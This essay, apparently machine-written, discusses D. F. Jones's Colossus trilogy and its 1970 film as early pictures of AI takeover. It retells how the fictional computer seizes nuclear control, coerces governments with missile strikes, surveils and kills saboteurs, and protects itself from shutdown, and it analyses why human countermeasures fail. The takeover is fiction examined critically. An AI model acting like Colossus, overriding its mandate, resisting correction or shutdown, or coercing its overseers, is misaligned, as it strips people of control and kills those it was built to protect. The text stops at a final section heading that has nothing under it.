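# D. F. Jones's Colossus novels and their place in the debate about AI takeover

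## Who wrote the Colossus novels, and why does the first one give a computer the nuclear weapons?

*Colossus* is a 1966 science fiction novel by the British writer Dennis Feltham Jones, who published as D. F. Jones. In the novel, the United States gives a computer, also called Colossus, irrevocable control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, Guardian, and the two link up and take over the world. Jones continued the story in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), and Universal released a film of the first book, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in 1970.

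The story still comes up in arguments about AI because it is an early and fairly detailed picture of an AI takeover, in which decisive power over the world passes from people to an AI system. The President of the United States gives Colossus the weapons that make its takeover possible, by written order and despite the misgivings of the man who built the computer.

### D. F. Jones

Jones began writing fiction late, after serving in the navy. The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction (1970) introduced his sea story "The Tocsin" by saying that he lived in Cornwall and had been a commander in the British Navy throughout the Second World War. He was only 21 or 22 when the war began, so he presumably reached that rank later. He held the decoration for officers of the Royal Naval Volunteer Reserve, which confirms his naval career.

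Sources disagree about Jones's birth year. His current publisher gives it as 1917 on Hachette Australia's *Colossus* page. *Dennis Feltham Jones*, a readers' forum entry on SFF Chronicles, lists his birth as 15 July 1918 in London and his death as 1 April 1981 in Cornwall. Neither cites a record. The full date seems more likely to be right, and it would make him 47 or 48 when his first novel appeared.

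Jones wrote eight novels, mostly about disasters. In *Implosion* (1967), a foreign power puts a sterility drug into Britain's reservoirs. In *Don't Pick the Flowers* (1971), drilling in the Pacific seabed releases vast quantities of trapped nitrogen, according to Hachette UK's *D. F. Jones* page.

Jones's own views on computers are unknown, and no interview or essay of his on the subject seems to be in circulation. The publisher's blurb for Lume Books' later e-book edition of *Colossus* attributes to him an "apprehensive attitude towards our future", but it doesn't quote him. The plot is also poor evidence, since a thriller writer needs the machine to be dangerous whatever he believes.

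The novel's title is also the name of the electronic computers that British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used against German army messages from 1944. The government kept those machines secret until the 1970s, so readers in 1966 could not have noticed the match. Jones, a wartime naval officer, might have heard the name, but no codebreaking work appears in the biographical notes from his publishers or from The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, and "colossus" is an obvious word for a very large machine. Without a document connecting the two, coincidence is at least as good an explanation.

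### The Cold War background

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the other side believes that the weapons would survive a surprise attack and that someone would then fire them. By the early 1960s there were reasons to doubt both.

One reason was the shortage of time. A bomber needed hours to cross the Arctic, but a missile from the Soviet Union could reach an American city in about thirty minutes. Radar would not detect it immediately, so a President had perhaps fifteen minutes to hear the report, decide whether to believe it and give an order. Britain was closer and had even less time, and "four-minute warning" became a common phrase there.

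The other was resolve. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, retaliating saves nobody and kills millions more people, so an enemy might gamble that a President would not go through with it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a side can make its threats more believable by giving up its freedom to back out. Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, took the idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "Doomsday Machine" deep underground, connected to a computer and to sensors all over the United States, that would destroy all human life if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil. The machine would retaliate automatically, but Kahn still thought it unacceptable, partly because nobody could control it.

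People also feared a war that no government had chosen. In October 1960 the new American warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon and signalled a large missile attack. Officers at the air defence headquarters in Colorado doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Fiction soon took up this fear. In Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), a technical fault sends American bombers to attack Moscow. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged general orders American bombers to attack the Soviet Union.

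Those two plots suggest opposite remedies. You want people checking a machine that might be faulty, but you might prefer a machine if the danger is a frightened or unbalanced person. The fictional American government in *Colossus* is worried about the second danger.

By 1966, computers already handled part of American defence. From 1958 the US Air Force had been running SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of enormous computers that took in radar reports over telephone lines, tracked aircraft approaching North America and worked out courses for the fighters and missiles that would intercept them. It could also steer some of the fighters by radio. Officers at the consoles still decided which blips were hostile and what to do about them. This arrangement, in which a weapon cannot fire without a person's decision, is now called having a human in the loop. SAGE was also a defence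 against bombers, with no control over the missiles that would destroy Soviet cities. In Jones's novel, the computer controls the nuclear missiles and can launch them without a person's approval.

### The case for the handover

The novel takes place in the United States of North America, apparently in the 1990s. Professor Charles Forbin created Colossus with, by his estimate, two or three thousand other minds, supported by thousands of technicians. Each part of the argument for giving Colossus the missiles sounds reasonable enough by itself.

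The first reason for giving Colossus the weapons is that, unlike a President, it can't panic, lose its temper or hate. Mark Yon's 2015 review, SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, quotes the novel on this point: "It shows no fear, no hate, no envy." Colossus can also take in more information than any person, and faster, which matters a great deal when a decision has to be made within minutes. Yon adds that the country can then spend less on its army and more on its people's welfare.

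A calm machine could still calmly decide to start a war, so the next premise restricts when it can act. According to the same passage, Colossus "cannot act at all as long as there is no threat." The argument depends mostly on this premise, which is about what is now called alignment, meaning making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The builders intend a machine that sits idle until somebody attacks, and they believe they have built one. But identifying a threat takes judgement. The radar at Thule registered the moon as a threat, and after the handover it is up to Colossus to decide what counts as one.

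Colossus is then sealed. Once it is running, "no human being can touch Colossus", in the words that Kirkus Reviews (1967) took from the novel, so no one can turn it off. Yon gives the reason that safeguards would make the machine vulnerable. A Soviet agent might reach an off switch meant for American officers, or an enemy might frighten a President into using it, and having no switch rules out both. The novel bears out the worry about agents, since one of Forbin's senior mathematicians turns out to be a Soviet spy.

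Schelling's logic gives a further reason to make Colossus impossible to stop, though neither Forbin nor the President raises it in the opening chapter. If the President could call Colossus off, an enemy could still gamble that he would back down, just as it could before the machine was built.

The seal that keeps out spies also keeps out an engineer who has found a mistake. Much of the later argument about AI depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources, improve itself and avoid shutdown. Colossus needs no such reasons to be safe from shutdown on its first day, because its owners have already protected it.

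Finally, the deterrent has to be public, because it can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. In the opening chapter, which the book site BingeBooks reproduces, the President plans to reveal the biggest secret in the nation's history all at once. He wants diagrams and photographs on international television, and a press conference with a handful of reporters, including one from the Russian agency. He expects this to "fix the cold war as well as any variety of hot". He also mentions that secrecy has prevented any detailed discussion of how to handle the announcement, and that he has talked it over only "in general terms" with his head of psychological warfare.

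### Forbin's doubts and the President's answer

That first chapter is mostly one conversation in the White House. Forbin has come to report that Colossus is ready, and he formally certifies that it meets every requirement and specification. He says he is uneasy only after that, over a Scotch.

He can't point to a fault, but he feels, "more by instinct than anything I can prove", that Colossus has very large side effects built in. His example is a new broad-spectrum insecticide that farmers in the novel's recent past had sprayed without thinking much about what else it would do. It killed all the insects that ate the red mite, while the mites thrived on it. The army had to go over thousands of acres with flame-throwers, people abandoned one or two small towns, and twenty years later there were still places where nobody could keep chickens.

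The insecticide worked as its makers designed it to, and as far as Forbin can tell, so does Colossus. But he doubts whether anyone has thought through what they were asking for. He tells the President that he hasn't had time to do so himself, and suspects that the President hasn't either.

The President first answers that the main object matters more than anything else, and that they can deal with lesser problems as they come up. When Forbin returns to the insecticide, the President says that the country beat the plague in the end. Forbin agrees, but says this was because people stopped using the poison. With Colossus, he says, "there is no way of walking back. The whole point is the Project's unstoppability." This is the best argument in the chapter, and the President never answers it. Dealing with problems as they come up is sensible for anything that can be changed afterwards, but Colossus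 is designed so that it can't be. The President replies that nobody knows what will happen in the future anyway, which if anything is a reason for keeping the switch.

Jones's President wants to be relieved of responsibility, a motive that has little to do with strategy. He says every President since Roosevelt has had to carry the responsibility for millions of lives. He recalls the sign on Harry Truman's desk, "The buck stops here," and expects Colossus to take that buck from him. Forbin sees that this wish for relief has stopped the President from listening to objections. Forbin then hands off responsibility in much the same way, remarking that this is one buck he has now passed to the President, and asks for his orders.

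Forbin makes one more attempt before the order is signed. He explains that Colossus carried out the last and most thorough check of itself. A group at Yale had spent a week studying the idea, another in Boston had checked their work, and they concluded that the machine would do the job better than people could. Colossus examined itself for three days and nights and was satisfied about an hour before this conversation. "It almost scares me," Forbin says. The final evidence that the system is sound comes from the system itself, and nobody in the room can check it. The President hears only good news, because they had wanted a better brain than their own and now have one. He dictates an order to activate Colossus at eight in the morning, a little over two days later.

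### The first reviews

Rupert Hart-Davis published the novel in London in 1966, and Putnam published it in the United States on 12 January 1967. Kirkus Reviews called its impact "stunning" and praised Jones for handling his material with "precision and assurance". In Britain, Alastair Bevan wrote in the February 1967 issue of *SF Impulse* that the theme was familiar but that Jones had made it compulsively readable. Publishers still quote similar praise. Hachette Australia uses the New York Times's "horrifying instalment of the man vs. machine competition", and Lume Books uses the Yorkshire Post's "It chilled my blood". Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so they are a poor guide to what critics thought overall, but they do show that the book was sold as a frightening thriller on a known theme.

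Judith Merril, a leading science fiction critic and anthologist, also reviewed it, in the December 1967 issue of The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, according to the bibliographic entry Author Wars' *Colossus*. The review must have been short, because most of her column that month was about Harlan Ellison's anthology *Dangerous Visions*, with a few short notices at the end, according to SF Magazines.

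Unlike Kirkus Reviews, Yon, who read the book in 2015, questioned whether a government would really hand over its weapons like this. He found the characters too trusting, expected a real project to have years of testing and numerous safeguards, and judged the novel's reasons for leaving the safeguards out "plausible, but not great".

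## How does Colossus take control, and why do the attempts to stop it fail?

In the novel, the President tells the world that the defence of the free world is now "the responsibility of a machine", a line quoted in Kirkus Reviews. According to Speculiction's *Review of Colossus by D.F. Jones* (2026), he also says that the armed forces will shrink by 70 per cent. The country therefore plans to cut most of its forces while giving the machine control of its missiles.

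Nobody can reach Colossus itself, which is the size of a large town and lies deep in the Rocky Mountains. According to Christopher Willard's 2020 reader review on Goodreads, the only way in is a guarded tunnel with lethal radiation. An intruder would need about four and a half feet of lead on all sides to survive, but the entrance is only three feet wide. People still control what lies outside the mountain, however, including Colossus's communication lines and the crews who service its missiles.

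### From a report to an ultimatum

Almost at once, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine. The President is furious with the CIA for missing it. The report is also a warning about Colossus, but one that is easy to overlook, since a defence computer is supposed to find hidden enemy weapons. The Soviets then make their machine, Guardian, public, and the Americans lose an option they may not have known they had, because even if Forbin found a way to take Colossus out of service, the country would have to face Guardian without it.

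Colossus next asks for a direct link to Guardian, although according to Hachette Australia's description of the book it "shouldn't be able to ask at all". Forbin discusses its purpose with Dr Cleo Markham, a cyberneticist and one of the duty chiefs in his programming office. She thinks Colossus could just about be seeking intelligence, presumably about its Soviet rival, but that this would mean it had a tortuous mind. Forbin prefers "complex, possibly devious, almost feminine", a phrase that several Goodreads reviewers quote with exasperation.

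Forbin is surprised but agrees to the link because the request seems compatible with defending the country. Guardian asks its own makers for the same thing, and both governments approve. This seems to be their last chance to refuse safely, if they still have one. Colossus already controls the missiles, and it might have responded to a refusal the same way it later responds when the leaders cut the link.

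The two machines build a common language from simple mathematics. They soon move on to science that nobody on either side knows, including new ideas about gravity. Colossus processes data over a hundred times faster than its builders expected, according to the publisher's summary on Goodreads. It compares all earlier human progress to a baby's crawling. The scientists try to monitor the exchange but can't keep up, so they no longer know what the machines are telling each other. They worry that the computers have outgrown the original estimates. The governments also fear that each machine will give away its own country's military secrets.

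The President and the Soviet Chairman therefore agree to cut the link. They believe the decision is theirs, and they are physically able to carry it out because the link depends on equipment outside the mountain. Both machines immediately demand the link back, and the leaders refuse.

Colossus then fires a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union, and Guardian fires one at Texas. The machines could shoot the missiles down but refuse to until their link is restored, so each leaves undefended the people it was built to protect. The President's private aide, Prytzkammer, dies of fright. The leaders give in, and from then on any government that refuses an order risks losing a city. The machines deal with the missiles, but not in time to save everyone. *Nuclear Holocausts*, Paul Brians's bibliography of atomic war in fiction, counts two thousand dead in Siberia.

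### Ruling without an army

Colossus has no robots or soldiers, so people have to do all its physical work. Engineers restore the link and build a voice that Colossus has designed for itself (until then it communicates by teleprinter). Heads of state read out its message to the world. When Forbin objects that it is late in the day, Colossus replies, "Day and night are one to us; man can work in shifts" (quoted in Chris Welbon's 2012 Goodreads review).

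People obey because they weigh each order separately against the loss of a city. Reconnecting a transmitter or putting up a camera is a small concession compared with a missile strike on Texas. Together, though, the orders make resistance harder. For instance, the machines tap the hotline between Washington and Moscow, so the two leaders can no longer secretly plan a joint refusal, as they did when they cut the link. The machines also aim the two arsenals at the rest of the world, so no country is left outside the threat and free to organise resistance.

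After Siberia, nobody doubts that Colossus will fire, including the Americans, who had wanted an enemy to be certain of it. But people will give in only if they also expect obedience to keep them safe. Colossus gives them reason to expect this by dealing with the missiles once it has its link.

Colossus also has to notice disobedience, and its cameras and microphones soon watch Forbin constantly. This surveillance lets it use a weapon that can only destroy things to enforce detailed orders. The novelist William Hertling, in a 2013 review, thought that superior intelligence, total surveillance and disregard for human life gave the machine every advantage.

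Some readers find the surrender too easy. Alexander Peterhans, another Goodreads reviewer, expected more discussion of the demands, and at least some anger at Forbin and his team. Mark Yon, in SFFWorld, doubted that the world's powers would accept a machine's rule for the greater good. Yon's doubt is reasonable, but Jones's governments submit out of fear, and some of their people immediately start working against the machine. Peterhans's objection is stronger for the later demands, when no missile is in the air and there is more time to argue.

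### The attempts to disarm it

Forbin confers with Academician Kupri, Guardian's chief scientist, who shares his fears. They can't reach the computers, so they plan to have crews in both countries slowly disable the missiles' warheads during routine maintenance, when the crews have a reason to be working on them. If the plan succeeded, Colossus could still give orders but would have no way to enforce them.

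The plan to disarm the missiles under cover of routine work is a good one, and probably the best available, but the crews have to go slowly to avoid suspicion, which gives the machines more time to notice. They also have to disarm both arsenals, because the machines now act together and a working Soviet missile threatens an American city as much as an American missile would.

Guardian first has Soviet agents execute and behead Kupri for "anti-machine activities". The machines then order the deaths of other Guardian scientists, whom they consider redundant. Kupri's execution protects the machines from an existing plot, while the other killings remove people who might understand Guardian well enough to harm it later, whether or not they have done anything. Willard suggests that Colossus wants Forbin to be the only scientist left who knows how it works. The killings also leave Forbin without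 the partner who could have organised the Soviet half of the plan.

By this time Forbin is practically under house arrest and is the machine's spokesman. He needs to talk to his colleagues without Colossus hearing, so he takes advantage of its failure to understand sex. According to Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, Forbin claims that people need sex from time to time and so secures regular visits from Cleo Markham. She accepts a demotion so that Colossus won't think she is an important scientist. In the privacy of the bedroom they whisper about colleagues and possible sabotage, and Markham carries messages to and from the others. Blake, a mathematician in the programming office, leads the work outside.

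Markham and Forbin pretend to be lovers so that they can exchange secret messages, and the romance becomes real, since Markham has been in love with Forbin all along. Colossus accepts the explanation and gives them the privacy they need. Hertling asked, with some disbelief, whether this was really the only way to let two scientists communicate in secret.

The conspirators can hide their planning in the bedroom, but to carry out the plan somebody has to tamper with a warhead, and Colossus controls the warheads. Colossus detects the sabotage and detonates a tampered warhead in its silo in the United States. It then uses a Soviet missile to destroy Los Angeles, which disarming American missiles could not have prevented.

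Colossus had already caught the sabotage when it fired on Los Angeles. It destroyed the city as punishment, to discourage another attempt. The Americans had wanted Colossus partly because it wouldn't hesitate as a President might.

The conspirators' secrecy didn't help them either. In a 2022 Goodreads review, James Steele found it curious that the characters speculate endlessly about Colossus but don't ask it what it wants until it has a voice. A frank answer might not have saved them, but they would have learned how Colossus regarded interference before they risked a city by trying it.

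### The last conversation

Forbin hears of the explosion in the silo while arguing with Colossus about its plans for improving humanity. Colossus has already announced its rule, calling itself "the voice of world control" and offering people a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied death".

Colossus justifies its rule mostly by comparing how many people would be harmed with and without it. According to Willard, it holds that killing millions of people now is right if it prevents the suffering and death of tens of millions later. Willard objects that the same reasoning would justify killing everybody painlessly, since that would end all future suffering. This is a good objection to someone who cares only about reducing suffering. But Colossus also promises plenty and contentment, so it apparently sees some value in people living well, which killing everybody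 would make impossible.

A bigger problem with the figures is that the tens of millions are a forecast by a machine whose reasoning nobody can check any more, while the deaths in Siberia and Los Angeles have already happened, and the machines caused them. Colossus does have a point about war, however, because once the joined machines control both arsenals, the United States and the Soviet Union can't fight the nuclear war that everyone feared. According to Steele, nuclear disarmament even begins, because Colossus has assigned each missile a target and needs no others. People might reasonably be glad of this and still object to what they lose, including their freedom to refuse. Colossus tells them openly, "We can coexist, but only on my terms."

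Colossus also orders Forbin to have the Isle of Wight, off the south coast of England, cleared of its inhabitants so that people can build an even more advanced computer there. Forbin, in anguish over Los Angeles, asks Colossus to kill him. It refuses and tells him that he will come to respect and love it in time, as the rest of humanity will. This is an odd prediction from a machine that says it has every attribute of the human mind except emotion. At the press conference near the start of the book, someone asked it to explain love, and it could say only that love is an emotion. Forbin told the reporters that a computer could neither feel love nor evaluate it.

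Forbin's answer is "Never!", and the book ends with one more word, "Never?" Goodreads reviewers disagree about who says it. Willard attributes it to Colossus, which would make it a confident reply. Another reader attributes it to Forbin, in which case he doubts himself within seconds of swearing that he won't give in. It could also be the narrator's question to the reader, and all three readings fit. Speculiction wondered at first whether this was an ending at all, but decided that Jones had taken his idea to its logical conclusion. That seems right, since Forbin has nothing left to try and the only open question is how he will come to feel about it.

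### What does Colossus want?

Readers disagree about whether Colossus is carrying out its original purpose too literally or has acquired aims of its own. Welbon takes the first view, and says that Forbin slowly realises that the machine's goals follow naturally from its programming to protect people. Much of the plot supports this. Joining with Guardian is an effective way to prevent a war with the Soviet Union, and Colossus begins the announcement of its rule with an offer of peace. Even the violence fits if Colossus counts a severed link or a disabled warhead as a threat, because its builders promised that it would act only when there was a threat.

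Steele thinks that Colossus exceeds its programming and takes over the world to protect its own existence. A paperback blurb reproduced on PaperBackSwap also describes the linked computers as developing "startling and unexpected abilities - and aims". Colossus's request for a link supports this view, since nobody had thought it could ask for anything. So does its missile ultimatum, in which it leaves Texas undefended to get the link back.

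Colossus's willingness to fire on people who interfere with it is weak evidence of new aims, because a machine that wanted only to prevent war would also have reasons to protect itself and its link with Guardian. Its own explanations aren't much better evidence, since it gives most of them after it has won, to people whose obedience it wants.

The novel can also be read politically, with less emphasis on the machine's motives. Pamakho (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science Fiction and the Spirit of the 1960s*, places Colossus under the heading "machine as a monster", a metaphor for the failures of the Establishment. Willard similarly thinks the novel, with its shouting and bullying President, is as much about absolute power as about AI. This reading explains why Jones spends so many pages on the President's temper, but not what the computer does.

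The Americans gave Colossus the job of defending their country and its allies, but it later destroys Los Angeles for the sake of humanity as a whole. It is therefore following its instructions literally only if they amounted to "prevent war" rather than "defend the United States". The novel leaves some room for that reading, since the President talked about ending the cold war.

The computer on the Isle of Wight is harder to explain in this way. In Willard's account, Colossus will go on protecting people while the new machine pursues only knowledge and truth. More knowledge might improve the defences, but Colossus presents it as a goal in its own right, even though Forbin's team built Colossus to guard against attack.

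## What do the 1970 film and the two sequels change?

The film retells the takeover and, like the first novel, ends with Forbin refusing to love the machine. The sequels begin five years later, when most people have got used to it.

### The film

Joseph Sargent, who had worked on television series such as *Star Trek*, directed *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. James Bridges wrote the script and later made *The China Syndrome*, about an accident at a nuclear power station. They kept most of the novel's plot, including the missile ultimatum and the pretended love affair, but several changes affect the story's meaning.

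The film leaves out Forbin's doubts before the handover. It opens with a long, wordless sequence in which Forbin, played by Eric Braeden, walks through the enormous computer and switches it on. A critique on the University of Southern California's Scalar site describes any doubts about trusting the scientists as "strangely absent" and objects that Forbin escapes blame. According to the review site Moria, a modern version would make him the villain. In the novel he is just as responsible, but he sees the main objection and puts it to the President. Without that scene, the takeover looks more like an accident that nobody foresaw.

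The missile ultimatum also ends differently. In the film, Colossus shoots down the Soviet missile heading for Texas, but the American one destroys a Siberian oil complex and a nearby town. In the novel, the machines intercept the missile before it lands, although people in Siberia still die. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a close study of the film's computer, points out that the Russians had already given in but couldn't reconnect Guardian in time. People in the film therefore have less reason to think that obedience will keep them safe. The public doesn't learn that the computers have attacked anybody, because both governments lie. The Americans say that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite.

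The film's Colossus is better at hiding what it knows. Sci-fi Interfaces notes that it can launch the missiles but not aim them, so it must order people to aim them at the countries it doesn't yet control. This delights Forbin's side, because the work gives technicians an excuse to open the warheads and replace the triggers with fakes, a job they had expected to take three years. When two programmers try to overload the computer with a doctored test program, Colossus has them shot, but it lets the work on the warheads continue until it is ready to address the world. Then it announces that it has been watching all along and blows up two missiles, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, killing thousands of people.

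The film has a lower death toll than the novel, in which Colossus punishes the sabotage by destroying Los Angeles. But the film's conspirators are worse off in one respect, because they had taken the machine's silence as a sign that they were winning. They are also careless. Officials discuss the plan in the White House Situation Room, surrounded by telephones that Colossus can listen through, whereas the novel's conspirators send messages by courier. The novel makes the better case that sabotage was hopeless, because its conspirators were more careful and still failed.

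Colossus acquires a voice in both versions. In the film, it uses a synthesised voice, supplied by the actor Paul Frees, to address the world on television as World Control. It says it has killed thousands to prevent the deaths of millions, and promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease. In the speech as quoted in TCM's *The Forbin Project*, Colossus predicts that people will come to defend it out of "the most enduring trait in man: self-interest". It adds that being dominated by a machine is easier on human pride than being dominated by other people. Neither claim is tested in the film, but events in the sequels are relevant to both.

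The film also moves the site of the successor computer from the Isle of Wight to Crete, whose half a million people will have to leave. The change is minor, but it makes the film inconsistent with the sequels, in which Jones went back to the Isle of Wight.

The last change is to the ending. The film ends with Forbin's "Never!" and omits the novel's doubtful "Never?". In a reader's review on the Goodreads page for *The Fall of Colossus*, Anne Hamilton calls the film an all-time favourite, mainly for this scene, and sees hope in Forbin's defiance. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the computers as in charge and "likely to stay that way", and takes the underlying message to be that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a world war, than to surrender our autonomy. Forbin's "Never!" fits that message, although he has no plan to back it up. The film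 loses the hint that he might come round to Colossus, which Jones used as the basis for the first sequel.

### Reception and the abandoned remake

Universal opened the film at a single New York cinema in early May 1970, without publicity, and it took $7,473 in its first week. The studio withdrew it and tried again in Los Angeles in August under its longer title. By October it had taken $308,828 at the cinemas that *Variety* tracked, against a budget of about $2 million. Even allowing for other cinemas, the film clearly flopped. It had no stars. The studio had wanted Charlton Heston or Gregory Peck, but according to a TCM festival note, Sargent and the producer, Stanley Chase, insisted on an unknown to make the plot more believable. Control Data Corporation lent the production computer equipment in return for publicity. The equipment was reportedly worth $4.8 million, more than twice the film's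 budget.

The critics were kinder. Vincent Canby wrote in the *New York Times* that the film was "no Dr. Strangelove" but full of surprising humour and intelligence. Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* also liked it, though he thought it lacked an effective ending. It was nominated for the 1971 Hugo for best dramatic presentation, but the voters chose to give no award that year. Later opinion has also been favourable. In a 2010 review excerpted on Rotten Tomatoes, Ian Berriman of *SFX* magazine praised the film for "calmly stating the facts".

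Universal and Imagine Entertainment announced a remake in 2007, with Ron Howard as the likely director. Will Smith joined in 2010, and at least three writers worked on the script, the last in 2013. Nothing seems to have come of it since. A description from 2010 suggests that the remake would have changed the story a good deal by giving power to a person, a misunderstood genius who comes to rule thanks to the first sentient computer. Jones had already tried something like this in the first sequel.

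### Life under Colossus

In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), Forbin and Cleo Markham are married and live on the Isle of Wight with their small son. The new computer covers the whole island, and the original one in the Rocky Mountains is switched off. Forbin is Colossus's Director of Staff. He talks to it alone in a room called the Sanctum and has become fond of it, much as it predicted.

By some measures Colossus's rule is a success. War and poverty are gone, and people work only 23 hours a week, according to the Goodreads reviewer Bhakta Jim. For entertainment they watch battles between unmanned replicas of First World War battleships. These battles have replaced most sport and much of the rivalry between nations.

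Colossus rules harshly in *The Fall of Colossus*. It has secret police, and it beheads people for anti-machine activities, within fifteen minutes of getting conclusive evidence by Hamilton's account. Art and abstract creation are banned, according to Hachette's description of the novel. Christopher Willard says in his Goodreads review that countries above their population limit must eliminate the old, the sick and the insane. Another reader there noticed that nobody seems to mind much as long as they aren't killed themselves. In the film, Colossus said that people would defend it out of self-interest, which seems to describe this contented majority fairly well.

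It is less accurate about the Sect, a growing movement that worships Colossus as a god. Its members arrest the machine's enemies. They also call Forbin "Father Forbin" and treat him as a kind of pope, which disgusts him, although he keeps his job. Colossus had to threaten cities in the first novel to get people to do its work, but five years later it has volunteers, some of them more zealous than fear alone would make them.

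Colossus couldn't explain love in the first novel, and it now runs research centres to study it. In one experiment, Dellinger writes, it tests whether an artist will give up his life to try to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. Another tests whether lovers will leave each other for better jobs and partners. Willard wonders why Colossus bothers to keep a planet full of people it has to police, and suggests that it wants to learn about emotion. If so, it has acquired an aim that its builders never gave it, since it doesn't need to understand emotion to prevent a war, although doing so might help it anticipate rebels.

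Cleo suffers the worst of these experiments. She belongs to the Fellowship, a secret group that wants to destroy Colossus, and after her arrest the machine sends her to a centre on Tahiti for three months. A man there rapes her repeatedly to test the Roman legend in which the abducted Sabine women came to accept their captors. Jones has her grow attached to him. Readers object to this more than to anything else in the trilogy, and they are right to. Pam Baddeley points out on Goodreads that the narrator presents it as true fulfilment for women in a future where the sexes are supposedly equal. The subplot also spoils a good idea. A machine that experiments on people it can't understand could have been frightening because it draws the wrong conclusions, but here Jones seems to endorse the machine's conclusion.

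### Switching it off

The Fellowship has no realistic chance against Colossus until Cleo, alone on a beach with her son and a radio, receives a message from Mars. The Martians say they are worried that Colossus might extend its rule to their planet, and they offer to help destroy it. They ask for a circuit diagram of one of its input terminals and a sample of the information fed into it. Blake, the mathematician from the first book, leads the Fellowship and is also Colossus's Director of Input, so he can supply both. After Cleo's arrest he persuades Forbin to take her place. Forbin travels in disguise to Newfoundland to send the material and then to Central Park in New York, where he receives a mathematical problem. Blake feeds it into Colossus, which starts making mistakes in its speech and then breaks down.

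In the first novel, the conspirators went after the warheads because they couldn't reach the computer. The Martian plan works through Colossus's inputs, which it can't close because it needs information about the world to govern it. The film's programmers tried much the same thing with their test program, but the Martians are clever enough to write a problem that Colossus can't handle.

The Martians are also far cleverer than Forbin and Blake, who can't understand the problem and have only the Martians' word for what it will do and why they are offering it. In the first novel, Forbin found it almost frightening that Colossus had done its own final check. Here he takes a similar risk, though he has better excuses, because his wife is captive and he has no other plan.

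As it fails, Colossus tries to warn him of a threat from space that it had been preparing to meet. Blake isn't interested. He wants to take Colossus's place, and immediately threatens the world's capitals with the automated battleships that had entertained the public under its rule. Colossus's remark in the film about being dominated by other people applies quite well to Blake, although his regime is too brief to compare with Colossus's. Observers report two objects leaving the orbit of Mars, and a radio message repeats: "Forbin, we are coming. Do not restart Colossus."

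Colossus was the only thing on Earth preparing to deal with the Martians, so shutting it down ends those preparations. Nobody thought this side effect through, just as nobody thought through the side effect of the insecticide in the first novel's opening chapter.

### Asking it back

In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians arrive as two black spheres, which turn out to be the living moons Phobos and Deimos. They want half of Earth's oxygen to protect them from radiation from the Crab Nebula. Taking it would kill about a quarter of humanity. They restart the parts of Colossus that run everyday life because they need a working society to build their Collector, the machine that will extract the oxygen. According to Dellinger, Forbin holds the world government together by bluff.

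A five-minute test of the Collector devastates part of England. After the Martians subdue him with a mental assault, Blake proposes restarting the original Colossus, although he and his men spent years trying to destroy the machine. He takes a small team of them to Colorado, where they risk their lives to break into the mountain, which was meant to keep everyone out.

Once it has the facts, Colossus takes the Martians' side. It has worked out that the Sun will one day swell and engulf the Earth but not Mars, so people will eventually need Mars as a refuge. As in the first novel, it weighs present deaths against future ones, but over a much longer period. Astronomers expect the Sun to become a red giant in about five billion years, so it is hard to see why anybody would have to lose half the oxygen at once. Colossus soon suggests that there may be a solution both sides can accept.

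Forbin doesn't hear about this. He has taken command of the battleships at Portsmouth, and he dies using their guns to destroy the Collector. Colossus, which has regained control of the nuclear weapons, then agrees to a compromise with the Martians. A smaller Collector will take the oxygen slowly enough to leave human life undisturbed, and people will be able to move to Mars when the Sun expands. It isn't clear how much credit Colossus deserves for this. The Martians settle only after Forbin has destroyed their machine, so his defiance may have helped the negotiations, even though he didn't know they were possible.

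The sequels complicate the first book's warning. In the first novel, people can't switch Colossus off because it is sealed inside a mountain. By the third, *Colossus and the Crab*, they have switched it off and find that they can't run or defend the world without it. The back cover, reproduced on the book's Goodreads page, calls Forbin "BETRAYER OF MANKIND" for having switched it off.

That doesn't show that the handover was a good idea. Jones invented the Martians for the sequels, and almost any ruler looks better once an invasion begins. Colossus is also partly to blame for people's helplessness, because it took charge of their weapons and prepared for the threat from Mars without telling anybody. Willard says that when Forbin asks Colossus what it is thinking about, it replies that he wouldn't understand. If it had explained itself, the Fellowship might have been more suspicious of a friendly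 message from Mars.

In Dellinger's summary, the trilogy ends with Colossus as humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves. Colossus will presumably decide when they have, since it controls the missiles again.

### Contradictions and verdicts

The first two novels are inconsistent in several details. The first is set in the 1990s, and the second, supposedly five years later, is set in the second half of the twenty-second century. Cleo is 35 in the first book and 28 in the second, while Forbin stays in his early fifties. Guardian's full name changes from Guardian of the Socialist Soviet Republics to Guardian of Democratic Socialism. These inconsistencies suggest that Jones didn't reread the first book very carefully, but they don't affect the story's argument.

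Readers generally rank *The Fall of Colossus* below the original, though just over half of its 518 Goodreads ratings are four or five stars. Several reviewers there complain about the contradictory dates as well as Cleo's captivity, and a few object to the Martians. Baddeley thinks the characters are weaker for needing aliens to rescue them. This is a reasonable criticism, but a human victory would have been hard to believe after the first novel, in which Colossus defeated everything people tried. In one of the more favourable reviews, on StoryGraph, markk calls the first novel a minor classic and the second an enjoyable sequel. Although markk finds the continuity errors glaring and the rape subplot disgusting, the reviewer thinks the depiction of Colossus's global management makes up for them.

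Another author recommends the third book, *Colossus and the Crab*, on its Shepherd page, calling it the most engaging of the three and full of tense moments.

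## How has the story been used in the debate about AI takeover, and do its premises hold up?

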